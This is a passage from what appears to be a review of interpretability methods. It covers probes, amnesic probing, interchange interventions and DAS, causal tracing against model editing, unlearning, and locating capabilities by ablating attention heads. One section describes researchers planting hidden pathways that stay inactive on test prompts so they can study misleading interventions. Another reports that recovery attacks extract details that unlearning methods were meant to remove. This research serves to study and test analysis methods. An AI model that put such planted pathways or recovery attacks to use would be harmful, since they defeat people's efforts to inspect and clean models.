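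The probes also read activations from after the last layer, where no attention follows, so removing depth there would show only that the final output step doesn't need it. Even for the top of the stack, removing its direction from the residual stream did far less damage than blocking attention. Part of the contrast between depth and the top of the stack therefore comes from the different interventions rather than the information itself.

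The attention result is solid for simple English sentences in which a model had to match a verb to its subject. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, the model used attention in both layers, so the researchers had to block it in both.

### Taking a truth probe apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly when judging factual statements, and studied its activations at layer 20 just before it output "True" or "False". An SAE let them split the probe's score into contributions from 16,384 features:

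probe score ≈ sum of (feature's strength × feature's alignment with the probe)

Alignment is the dot product of the two directions. A feature's contribution to the score is its alignment multiplied by its strength, so a well-aligned feature contributes nothing if it is inactive. For example, a feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of 0 adds 0, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 5 adds 1.5.

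The researchers ranked the features by their alignment with the probe, and again by how strongly each one affected the model's answer, as estimated from gradients. The two top-200 lists shared only 22 features, though chance would give about 2. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only by alignment flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

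They also compared several ways of choosing 16 features:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen by alignment and strength together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, although the paper's title suggests that the model didn't use what the probe detected. Removing the 16 features in the top row flipped nearly as many, and the researchers chose those features without reference to the model's answers. The probe therefore led to features that affect the model's answers, but alignment alone was a poor way to identify them because it doesn't account for how active each feature is.

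In a set of 800 statements, 86 answers flipped from "True" to "False" and 4 flipped the other way. Tiwari and colleagues take this as a sign that the features carry evidence for "True". But the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, so far more answers could flip in that direction. The flip rates were 12% for "True" answers and 4% for "False" answers, which still favours their interpretation, though less strongly. The main results come from one layer of one model.

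*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly mixed results in two larger models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro. Both can interpret and generate images, using a separate pathway for each and a shared language model. When the researchers removed a direction associated with the image-generation pathway while the models answered text-only questions, accuracy on spatial questions fell more than accuracy on logic questions, by 16.8 points in BAGEL and 8 in Janus-Pro. Probes could also read spatial information from the image-understanding pathway, but removing directions there impaired performance broadly. The models may use that information, but it may be too entangled with other information to remove separately.

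### Erasing a property

*Amnesic probing* combines a probe with an intervention. Researchers remove a property from the activations, let the rest of the model run, and measure how its output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied it to BERT, which predicts words from their context. In the simplest case, they train a linear probe with weights w and remove its direction from every activation h:

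h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

If h = (2, 1) and w = (1, 1), then w · h = 3 and w · w = 2, so h′ = (2, 1) − 1.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5). The probe's weighted sum is now 0 for this and every other activation, so this probe can't tell them apart. But another probe might find the property along a different direction, so the researchers train a new probe on what is left, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

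Removing any direction from an activation can make a model's predictions worse, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives their results for BERT's last layer, where activations have 768 dimensions. BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before any removal, because in this test its input included the words it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
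| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Detailed part of speech | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Broad part of speech | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94% | 94% |

The model clearly uses part-of-speech information. Probes can easily read phrase boundaries, but removing that information doesn't harm the model's performance. The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing the same number of random dimensions did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also found practically no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal, though they tested only six properties, too few to establish much about the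 correlation.

The result for phrase boundaries applies only to the last layer. The researchers suggest that earlier layers may already have used the boundaries. When the researchers hid the words that BERT had to predict, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about 1 point, slightly more than random removal did.

Amnesic probing can also remove too much or too little. Properties that tend to occur together may share directions, so erasing one can damage the others. As a check, the researchers supplied the true labels for the erased property and retrained the output step. This restored accuracy for every property except grammatical relations. The method can leave information behind because it removes only what linear probes can find.

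### Interchange interventions

Erasing a property can show that the model needs it, but not how the model uses it. An *interchange intervention* tests a specific account of the computation. Researchers write down a simple algorithm the model might be using, swap the value of one of the algorithm's variables, and check whether the corresponding swap inside the model gives the same answer.

A model that adds three numbers might first add two of them to get a subtotal S, then add the third. Suppose researchers think one activation holds S.

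1. They choose a *base* prompt, "2 + 3 + 4 =". Here S is 5 and the answer is 9.
2. They choose a *source* prompt, "6 + 1 + 8 =". Here S is 7 and the answer is 15.
3. They work out what the algorithm would output on the base prompt if S were 7 instead of 5. It would be 7 + 4 = 11.
4. They run the model on the base prompt, but replace the activation with the one from the source prompt.

If the model answers 11, it supports their account. Other accounts predict different answers:

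| What the activation supplies | Answer after the swap |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 9 |
| The subtotal | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| The final answer | 15 |
| Only the first number | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| Only the second number | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 |

The swap is ordinary activation patching, but it has to produce one particular answer, as in the earlier test that replaced an internal 38 with 52.

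One success could be luck, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs on which the model's answer matches the algorithm's. The pairs must be chosen carefully, because some can't show whether the activation holds the subtotal. With "1 + 4 + 8 =" as the source, for example, the subtotal is again 5, so the predicted answer is 9 whether the activation holds the subtotal or nothing.

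### Finding the right directions

A variable rarely occupies a neat set of neurons. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for it along other directions. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output True only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons mix the inputs by rotating them through 20 degrees:

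h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs True if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero. It gives the right output for all four possible inputs.

Suppose researchers swap the first input from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1). The algorithm predicts True, because both inputs would then be 1. If the researchers assume that h₁ holds the first input, they replace its value of −0.34 with 0.60. The total is then 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs False. The test fails even though the network uses the first input separately.

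If they first undo the rotation, the first coordinate is x₁. Changing it from 0 to 1 and rotating back gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The total is now 0.08, and the network outputs True, as predicted.

In a real model, nobody knows the rotation in advance, so DAS learns it with gradient descent while keeping the model's weights fixed. On each training pair, it rotates the base and source activations, replaces a chosen number of the base's coordinates with the source's, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the model. It then adjusts the rotation so that the model's answers match the algorithm's predictions more often. Researchers measure accuracy on new pairs.

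DAS requires researchers to decide how many coordinates to swap. A later version, Boundless DAS, learns that number too, by giving each coordinate an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) used Boundless DAS to search for causal variables in Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that receives two pairs of items and outputs true if the items match in both pairs or in neither. They found directions for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", and 100% of the interchange tests succeeded. They couldn't split these directions further into representations of the individual items, so the network seems to represent the relation itself.

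They also got 100% on a language task, where a model judged whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". The directions that seemed to represent implication split into a representation of each word. Swapping both words at once also swaps the relation between them, so the test succeeded without the model representing implication itself. A perfect score shows that the activation supplies what the algorithm needs at that step, but a simpler variable may explain the score equally well.

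### The benchmark's causal variable track

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark has a track for comparing methods of finding causal variables, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. A model might first work out this position and then look up the letter beside it. Suppose the base prompt labels its choices A to D, and the source prompt labels its choices W to Z, with the right answer third. Copying the position from the source run into the base run should make the model answer "C", while copying the letter should make it answer "Y".

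Another variable is the carried digit in two-digit addition. For 17 + 25, the units add to 12, so the algorithm carries a 1 and outputs 42. For 30 + 47, the carry is 0. Replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should therefore change the answer from 42 to 32. Other variables stand for facts about a city, such as its continent and country.

The researchers compared DAS with methods that learn only which dimensions to swap from a fixed set. The sets were the activation's standard dimensions, SAE features and *principal components*, the directions along which activations vary most. The simplest method swaps the entire activation. The table shows accuracy in Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

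| Method | Position of the answer (ARC Easy) | City's continent | City's country | Carried digit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 74% (84%) | 75% (83%) | 58% (64%) | 54% (65%) |
| Standard dimensions | 69% (82%) | 68% (80%) | 53% (59%) | 47% (58%) |
| Principal components | 72% (83%) | 62% (74%) | 48% (54%) | 37% (56%) |
| SAE features | 55% (67%) | 64% (72%) | 50% (57%) | 38% (55%) |
| Entire activation | 47% (72%) | 53% (62%) | 47% (53%) | 35% (45%) |

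DAS usually did best, which is unsurprising because it was the only method that learned its directions from examples of the variable. SAE features had a lower average than the standard dimensions in all 16 comparisons, though sometimes by only a point. This is disappointing because SAEs are supposed to provide better units of meaning. One possible reason is that an SAE spreads the variable over many narrow features. The standard dimensions here are individual values in the residual stream, so this result has little bearing on whether MLP neurons are readable.

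No method found the carried digit convincingly. The scores for Gemma-2 2B were at chance, and Llama showed only faint signs of it. The models may encode the carry in a way these methods can't capture, or they may not carry at all. A model that adds with the helix Kantamneni and Tegmark described might not need a carried digit. The benchmark also leaves out prompts the model gets wrong, so even a high score wouldn't explain its mistakes.

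In the 2025 competition on this benchmark, one team entered two extensions of DAS that add nonlinear functions during training. Arad and colleagues report that in Llama, the simpler extension raised the average score on facts about cities from 75% to 84% for continents, from 58% to 70% for countries and from 63% to 72% for languages. On the carried digit in addition, it scored 53%, against 54% for DAS. The more flexible extension did about as well on cities and wasn't entered for addition. Arad and colleagues warn that nonlinear methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model.

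### When the alignment is too flexible

An *alignment map* is the function that converts activations into the coordinates researchers swap, such as the rotation in DAS. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if this map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions it can make any network appear to implement any algorithm for the task.

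The main assumption is that every input produces a different activation, so the activation identifies the whole input even if the model ignores most of it. A sufficiently complex map can then do the computation in place of the network, by working out what the algorithm would answer after a swap and choosing an activation that makes the network give that answer.

Sutter and colleagues found this problem in practice when they tested a simple algorithm for the indirect object task on Pythia models. With a complex nonlinear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

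Restricting DAS to rotations therefore provides protection, but it also makes DAS miss variables that the model encodes nonlinearly. Researchers have no agreed way to decide how much flexibility is too much. The same problem arises with probes, and in both cases it helps to compare the model with a randomised copy.

### When the intervention creates an unnatural state

Even a simple swap can create an activation the model would never produce by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. They also found that DAS, SAE reconstructions and patching with average differences all moved activations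 away from their natural distribution.

Unnatural activations are often harmless, because later layers may ignore the unusual part. But they can trigger a *hidden pathway*, a computation that never runs on ordinary inputs. If that pathway produces the predicted answer, the experiment appears to confirm a mechanism that the model doesn't use. Grant and colleagues reduced the divergence from natural activations by penalizing it during training. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this left interchange accuracy unchanged.

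Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily hidden pathways can mislead researchers by planting some in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions had depended on them. They ran DAS on the altered models in a task about choosing "he" or "she". When the pathways drove individual neurons outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of the successful swaps got most of their effect from the planted pathways.

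Liu and Chen made the pathways strong and easy to trigger, so these figures don't show how common the problem is in practice. The experiment does show that an optimiser will exploit such a pathway if one exists. Checking how far the altered activation lies from natural ones didn't help identify the misleading swaps, which on this task tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine swaps were.

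A better check is to examine what happens later in the model. Liu and Chen limited each later neuron to the values it normally takes when the model gives the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range, but was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual.

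In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps depended on neurons outside their normal range. Qwen2.5-7B may be different. When Liu and Chen kept DAS from using the directions that usually encode whether a subject is singular or plural, it still found swaps that changed the verb, and about 30% of those depended on abnormal activity in later layers.

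## Does finding where a fact is stored show where to change it?

Some facts a language model learns are wrong, and others go out of date. Retraining the whole model to correct one is expensive, so it would help to find the parameters that hold the fact and change only those. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced facts to one region of a model and rewrote them there. Many researchers took the successful edits as proof that the facts had been in that region, but later experiments showed that edits also succeed in places where tracing finds little.

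### Tracing one fact

Meng and colleagues' method, *causal tracing*, is a form of activation patching that uses random noise instead of a second prompt. For example, a model should complete the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The probabilities in this example are invented.

1. **Clean run.** On the original prompt, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.90.
2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens in "Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and the probability falls to 0.01.
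3. **Restored run.** They keep the noise but put back one activation from the clean run, at one token and one layer. The probability rises to 0.41.

The *indirect effect* of that activation is the probability in the restored run minus the probability in the corrupted run, or 0.40. Repeating the third step for every token and layer shows where restoration raises that probability.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoration helped at the end of the prompt in late layers, as expected, since the model is about to answer there. It also helped much earlier, at the last token of the subject's name, where restoring the activation at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Most of this early effect came from MLP layers. Restoring their outputs recovered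 up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

The researchers then restored clean activations while keeping the MLP outputs at that token corrupted. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. The answer must therefore depend on how the MLP layers in between process the subject's name.

Meng and colleagues proposed that these middle MLP layers take an input that encodes the subject and output stored information about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store a given fact equally well. Tracing changes only activations, so they had to change the layers' parameters to test whether those parameters store facts.

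### Rewriting the fact

An MLP layer multiplies the values of its neurons, k, by a matrix of parameters, W, to produce its output, v = Wk. *Rank-one model editing* (ROME) treats W as a lookup table, in which k is a key that identifies the subject and v is a value that encodes facts about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, researchers take three steps:

1. They run the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the neuron values at the last token. This gives the key, k*.
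2. They use gradient descent to find an output v* that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages other changes to how the model describes the Space Needle.
3. They alter W so that k* now produces v*:

W_new = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*) · k*)

C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, so that the edit changes their outputs as little as possible. If C is the identity matrix, it drops out of the formula. In that case, if k* is (1, 0), its old output is (2, 0) and v* is (3, 1), the edit adds the difference, (1, 1), to the output for k*. It adds nothing to the output for (0, 1), a key at right angles to k*, and half the difference to the output for (0.5, 0.8), which partly resembles k*. The change is called "rank-one" because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

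Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements, such as "Pierre Curie worked in medicine." After each edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the old one every time on the original wording and 96.4% of the time on paraphrases. On similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it preferred the correct answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also made the model prefer the new answer on the original wording, but it then preferred the correct answer on similar subjects only 40.4% of the time.

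ROME worked best at the last token of the subject's name, and its edits carried over best to paraphrases at layer 18, close to the peak that tracing had found. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation of where the model stores facts. However, they had compared two averages over many facts, which can agree even if tracing gives no useful guidance about any particular fact.

### Testing the link fact by fact

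Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison for each fact separately. They chose 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For many of these, tracing peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit. The researchers edited each fact at nine different layers and measured success as

rewrite score = (new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

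where both probabilities are for the false answer they wanted the model to give. If an edit raises this probability from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.49/0.98, or 0.5.

The tracing effect, which is meant to show where a model stores a fact, barely predicted how well an edit at a given layer would score. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

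These figures overstate the contrast a little. ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the 94.7% probably reflects mainly how badly it did there, and tracing had little left to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and varied what the edit had to achieve. For the Autonomous University of Madrid, the variants were:

| Editing problem | What the edit should do |
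| --- | --- |
| Error injection | Make the model say the university is in Sweden |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gives when the name is noisy |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Make it say "Spain" even when the name is noisy |

Across all these problems and methods, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Although that left much of the variation unexplained, tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The clearest relation appeared in fact forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points. Fact forcing closely resembles causal tracing, since both start from a noisy name and try to recover the right answer. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results. Surprisingly, tracing did no better on erasure, where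 knowing the location of the old fact ought to help most.

### The best layer depends mostly on the model

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tried editing each fact at every layer in three models. Choosing the best layer for each fact usually scored only slightly higher than using the one layer that worked best on average. The largest gap they discuss was for Gemma3-12B on a dataset of biographies, where choosing the best layer for each fact scored 93%, the best single layer scored 85%, and the layer picked by tracing scored 68%.

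The best layers differed between models but were similar across datasets. Datta and colleagues also found a way to predict the best layers with less computation. For each layer, they compute the parameter changes that would make the old answer more likely and those that would make the new answer more likely, then choose the layer where the two sets of changes are most alike. In GPT-2 XL, this method improved the overall editing score by an average of only 1.9% over tracing, and tracing did better than choosing layers at random. Averaged tracing results therefore roughly indicate which part of a model is easy to edit, which fits Meng and colleagues' original comparison, but they don't identify the right layer for a particular fact.

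One reason may be that the traced location depends on the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is gave a peak at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. The model's parameters were the same each time, so the peak can't simply be where the fact is stored. These are only a few examples, and different wordings might draw on different copies of a fact. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that different parameters support the same fact in different tasks.

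Further training can move the peak too. *Moir* (2026) found that the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 when the model was trained to follow instructions, though the paper still uses tracing to choose where to edit. It seems unlikely that this training moved the model's facts six layers up.

A fact may also not be stored in any single place. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that a name has to pass through before the model can complete a prompt about it, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first froze the name's activation at different layers to find the layer after which the name needs no more processing. On average, this was around layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B.

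They then tried skipping layers before that point. In each skipped layer, they replaced the activation for "Angela Merkel" with one from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" instead of "English", it didn't need the skipped layers. Most facts needed several layers, which were often not adjacent. In about 80% of cases, the researchers also found a second set of layers, usually deeper and larger, that could produce the same answer.

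Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works if it changes the activation at a stage the computation has to pass through, even if the fact comes from elsewhere. They call the view that specific MLP layers store facts "simplistic and misleading", although *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), published a month later, still describes the evidence for MLP storage as strong. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Hochman and colleagues replaced the input to whole layers. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how much the MLPs contribute, and facts could be spread over the MLPs of many layers. It's also unclear whether the model uses the second set of layers when nobody intervenes.

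An edit can fail even when it is made in the right place. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied models that fill in hidden tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Tracing and editing both pointed to roughly the same region as in ordinary models, the early-to-middle MLP layers at the end of the subject's name. But edits with long answers often failed, because the researchers had prepared them with the whole answer hidden, and the model later had to continue from partly filled answers. Also preparing the edits with partly filled answers largely fixed the problem, without changing where the edits were made.

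### What a successful edit proves

ROME searches for an output v* that makes the model produce "Paris". If the search succeeds at layer 18, the rest of the model can evidently turn something written there into "Paris". Success there would be good evidence that layer 18 had stored "Seattle" only if the same search failed at other layers.

Wang and Veitch (2025) ran this kind of check on truthfulness, a broader property than a single fact, in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* Earlier researchers had trained probes on all 1,024 attention heads of Alpaca-7B to distinguish true answers from false ones. They then made the model more truthful by adding a vector to the output of each of the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Wang and Veitch repeated this and compared it with editing 16 random selections of 16 heads. Editing the heads chosen with probes worked far better, which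 looks like strong evidence that those heads have a special role in truthfulness.

But the vectors came from the same activations as the probes. A head whose activations barely separate true answers from false ones would give a poor vector, so the comparison was biased against the random heads. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each selection of heads to make true answers more likely than false ones. At the probe-chosen heads, the trained edit worked about as well as one that could adjust the output of every attention layer, but it often worked just as well at the random heads.

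Editing sixteen heads together might be flexible enough to produce almost any behaviour, so they also tried editing 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. For five of these heads, the edit was as effective as editing all the attention layers, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

This is one behaviour in one model, and a trained edit adds information of its own, learned from thousands of pairs of true and false answers. Many heads can pass that information on to later layers, so a successful edit is weak evidence of what was there before. A fair test has to give other locations an equally well-optimised edit. *SCAN* (2026), for example, locates facts in much smaller units than layers and reports better results than other editing methods over 1,000 successive edits. Its gains could come from better locations or from the way it makes the change, and comparing whole methods doesn't separate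 the two.

A successful edit may not remove the old fact. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, used ROME to make thousands of separate edits, such as changing what Marie Curie discovered from radium to krypton. To restore the original answers, they then trained a single mask that sets a small share of the weights in the edited matrix to zero. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing 10% of the weights made the model prefer the original answer for 82% of edits that the mask had not been trained on, compared with 0.2% without the mask. In the other two models, the same kind of mask reversed 79% and 68% of new ROME edits.

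One mask couldn't contain the original answers to all those new questions, so the answers must still have been in the model. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME writes an unusually strong signal, which attracts so much attention in later layers that the old fact no longer reaches the output. When they applied the mask before editing, the edits' success rate fell from 98% to 38%. The experiment doesn't show where the old answers survived. They could be in other layers, or in the edited matrix itself, since ROME adds to the original weights rather than replacing them.

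### Four meanings of "where"

Hase and colleagues don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. They suggest that it answers a different question from editing. Tracing shows which activations carry information about the subject while the model processes a prompt, and editing shows which parameters someone can change to get another answer. Much of the disagreement about where models store facts comes from using one word for several things:

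| "Where" can mean | Test |
| --- | --- |
| Where someone can read the fact | Train a probe on activations and compare it with controls |
| Where the answer depends on it | Restore, replace or remove activations and observe the answer |
| Where someone can change the answer | Edit parameters in different places and compare the results |
| Which parameters hold the fact | Remove what they encode and check that nobody can recover the fact |

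Researchers have most directly compared how much an answer depends on a component with how easily the fact can be edited there. They found that the two agree roughly for a whole model but hardly at all for individual facts. Much less research compares ease of editing with how well a probe can read information from a component, and the results conflict. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, the heads with the best truth probes were no better places to edit. But *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) used probes to find the layers where a model first determines which sport an athlete plays, and found that edits there were more robust than edits at components chosen by their effect on the output.

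Claims about which parameters hold a fact are the hardest to test, because nobody knows the true answer for an ordinary model. Checking one localisation method against another shows only whether they agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this by deciding in advance which weights would store the facts. They further trained two models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own 5% of the eligible weights, chosen at random. Most of the model's weights were eligible. Training on text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while training on ordinary text could change all the model's weights.

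The researchers then tried to make the models forget half of the groups. Leading *unlearning* methods, which aim to remove information from a trained model, stopped the models from giving out the details. But they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks designed to recover the details often succeeded. When Boglioni and colleagues specified which weights a simple gradient-based method should change, it erased the details well and made them much harder to recover.

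So location can matter a great deal for erasing a fact, even though it matters little for changing only what the model says. Hase and colleagues may have missed this in their erasure test because they measured success by the model's output, and because a large tracing effect doesn't show which parameters hold the fact. The models in *LACUNA* are also unusually well suited to precise erasure, since ordinary training doesn't confine a fact to a known set of weights and may spread it over many that also hold other facts.

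## Can a broad capability be traced to particular components?

A capability such as school mathematics is much broader than recalling a single fact or choosing between "Mary" and "John". To solve a word problem, a model has to read the question, choose the operations, do the arithmetic and write the answer in the expected form. Researchers can still look for components that the model needs for such problems but can mostly do without elsewhere. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for attention heads of this kind for mathematics, coding, swearing and rhyming in six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

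### Estimating each head's effect from a few runs

The obvious method is to ablate one head at a time and measure the model's accuracy after each ablation. Llama-3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so this would mean running the whole test 1,024 times. Bair and colleagues instead ablate many heads at once and work out the individual effects afterwards. They assume that only a few heads matter much for any one capability, and that the effects of ablating several heads roughly add up:

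score ≈ score of the intact model + sum of the effects of the ablated heads

Suppose a model has only six heads and scores 80% when intact. The researchers run the test four times, with three heads ablated each time:

| Run | Heads ablated | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 70% |
| 2 | 1, 4, 5 | 40% |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6 | 50% |
| 4 | 3, 5, 6 | 80% |

Four runs can't determine six effects, so many explanations fit these scores exactly. For example, ablating head 1 might cost 10 points, ablating head 2 or head 5 might cost 30, and ablating head 3 might gain 30. But there is a simpler explanation, in which head 4 costs 30 points, head 1 costs 10 and the other heads have no effect. *Lasso*, the form of regression that Bair and colleagues use, favours simple explanations like this one because it minimises

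½ × average squared error + λ × (sum of the sizes of the effects)

The sizes add up to 100 in the complicated explanation and only 40 in the simple one.

For mathematics in Llama-3.1 8B, the researchers needed 100 runs. In each run, they ablated about 20 heads and gave the model 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They then ablated the five heads whose ablation they estimated would lower the score most, and tested the model on the full dataset. In one comparison, its score fell by 48.4 points. Ablating the top five heads from a search that tested every head separately lowered it by about the same amount, 47.9 points. A more thorough search, which repeated all 1,024 tests after choosing each head, found heads whose ablation lowered the score by 55.4 points.

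The quick method can overlook heads that back each other up, as some do in GPT-2's indirect object circuit. Each head was missing from only about two of the 100 runs, so a given pair had about a 4% chance of ever being missing together. *Weight Patching* (2026) found that neurons' effects aren't always additive either. Ablating a fairly small set could make a behaviour collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for it.

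### Five heads and a large loss

Over three searches, ablating the five heads lowered Llama-3.1 8B's score on GSM8K by an average of 40.6 points, from 78.5% to about 38%. Its average score on four general tests fell by only 1.0 point. Ablating five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by 6.0 points. When Bair and colleagues replaced the original five heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros, the score still fell by 36.3 points, so the zeros were not the main cause of the loss.

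Ablating the same heads also lowered the score on Arithmetic, a dataset of short calculations, by 60.2 points. Ablating the heads found using Arithmetic lowered the GSM8K score by 37.2 points. Two heads, head 21 in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 15, appeared in both searches, and ablating just these two lowered the GSM8K score by 35 points.

The other models and capabilities gave more varied results. The table shows the average loss, in percentage points, from ablating the five heads found for each capability:

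| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Swearing | Rhyming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 40.6 | 11.7 | 80.0 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 40.8 | 10.4 | 36.0 | 20.1 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 22.8 | 6.9 | 73.0 | 32.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 23.3 | 36.0 | 32.6 | 30.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 60.5 | 34.9 | 61.2 | 27.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 31.7 | 49.0 | 21.8 | 17.4 |

The general score never fell by more than 3.7 points. Bair and colleagues conclude that capabilities are more localised in larger models, but the evidence for this is weak. Small models start from lower scores, so they can lose fewer points. As a share of the original GSM8K score, the loss was 69% in the smallest Llama model, 62% in the middle one and 52% in the largest.

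The swearing results also need some caution. The score is the number of swear words a model produces in response to 12 prompts, half of which the researchers had also used to find the heads. If ablating a head made the model more likely to refuse or write asterisks, that head would count as a swearing head even though the model could still produce the words.

### Necessary heads and what they contribute

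Bair and colleagues describe the heads as necessary but not sufficient. When they kept only the heads they found for a task and ablated most of the others, the model did badly. The five mathematics heads therefore don't form a circuit that could reproduce the behaviour alone. The model also needs components that read the question, combine the numbers and write the answer.

In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues found that one of the two most important heads tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. These heads probably move the numbers to where MLP layers combine them, much as Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J, and may not do any mathematics themselves. Without them, the model would fail at addition even if the layers that add were undamaged.

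In the smallest Llama model, even the label "mathematics heads" seems to be wrong. Ablating the heads found using GSM8K lowered the GSM8K score from 32.9% to 10.1%, but the Arithmetic score only fell from 51.7% to 49.7%. These heads may help with something else that GSM8K requires, such as writing out several steps of reasoning, which researchers couldn't distinguish from mathematical ability using GSM8K alone.

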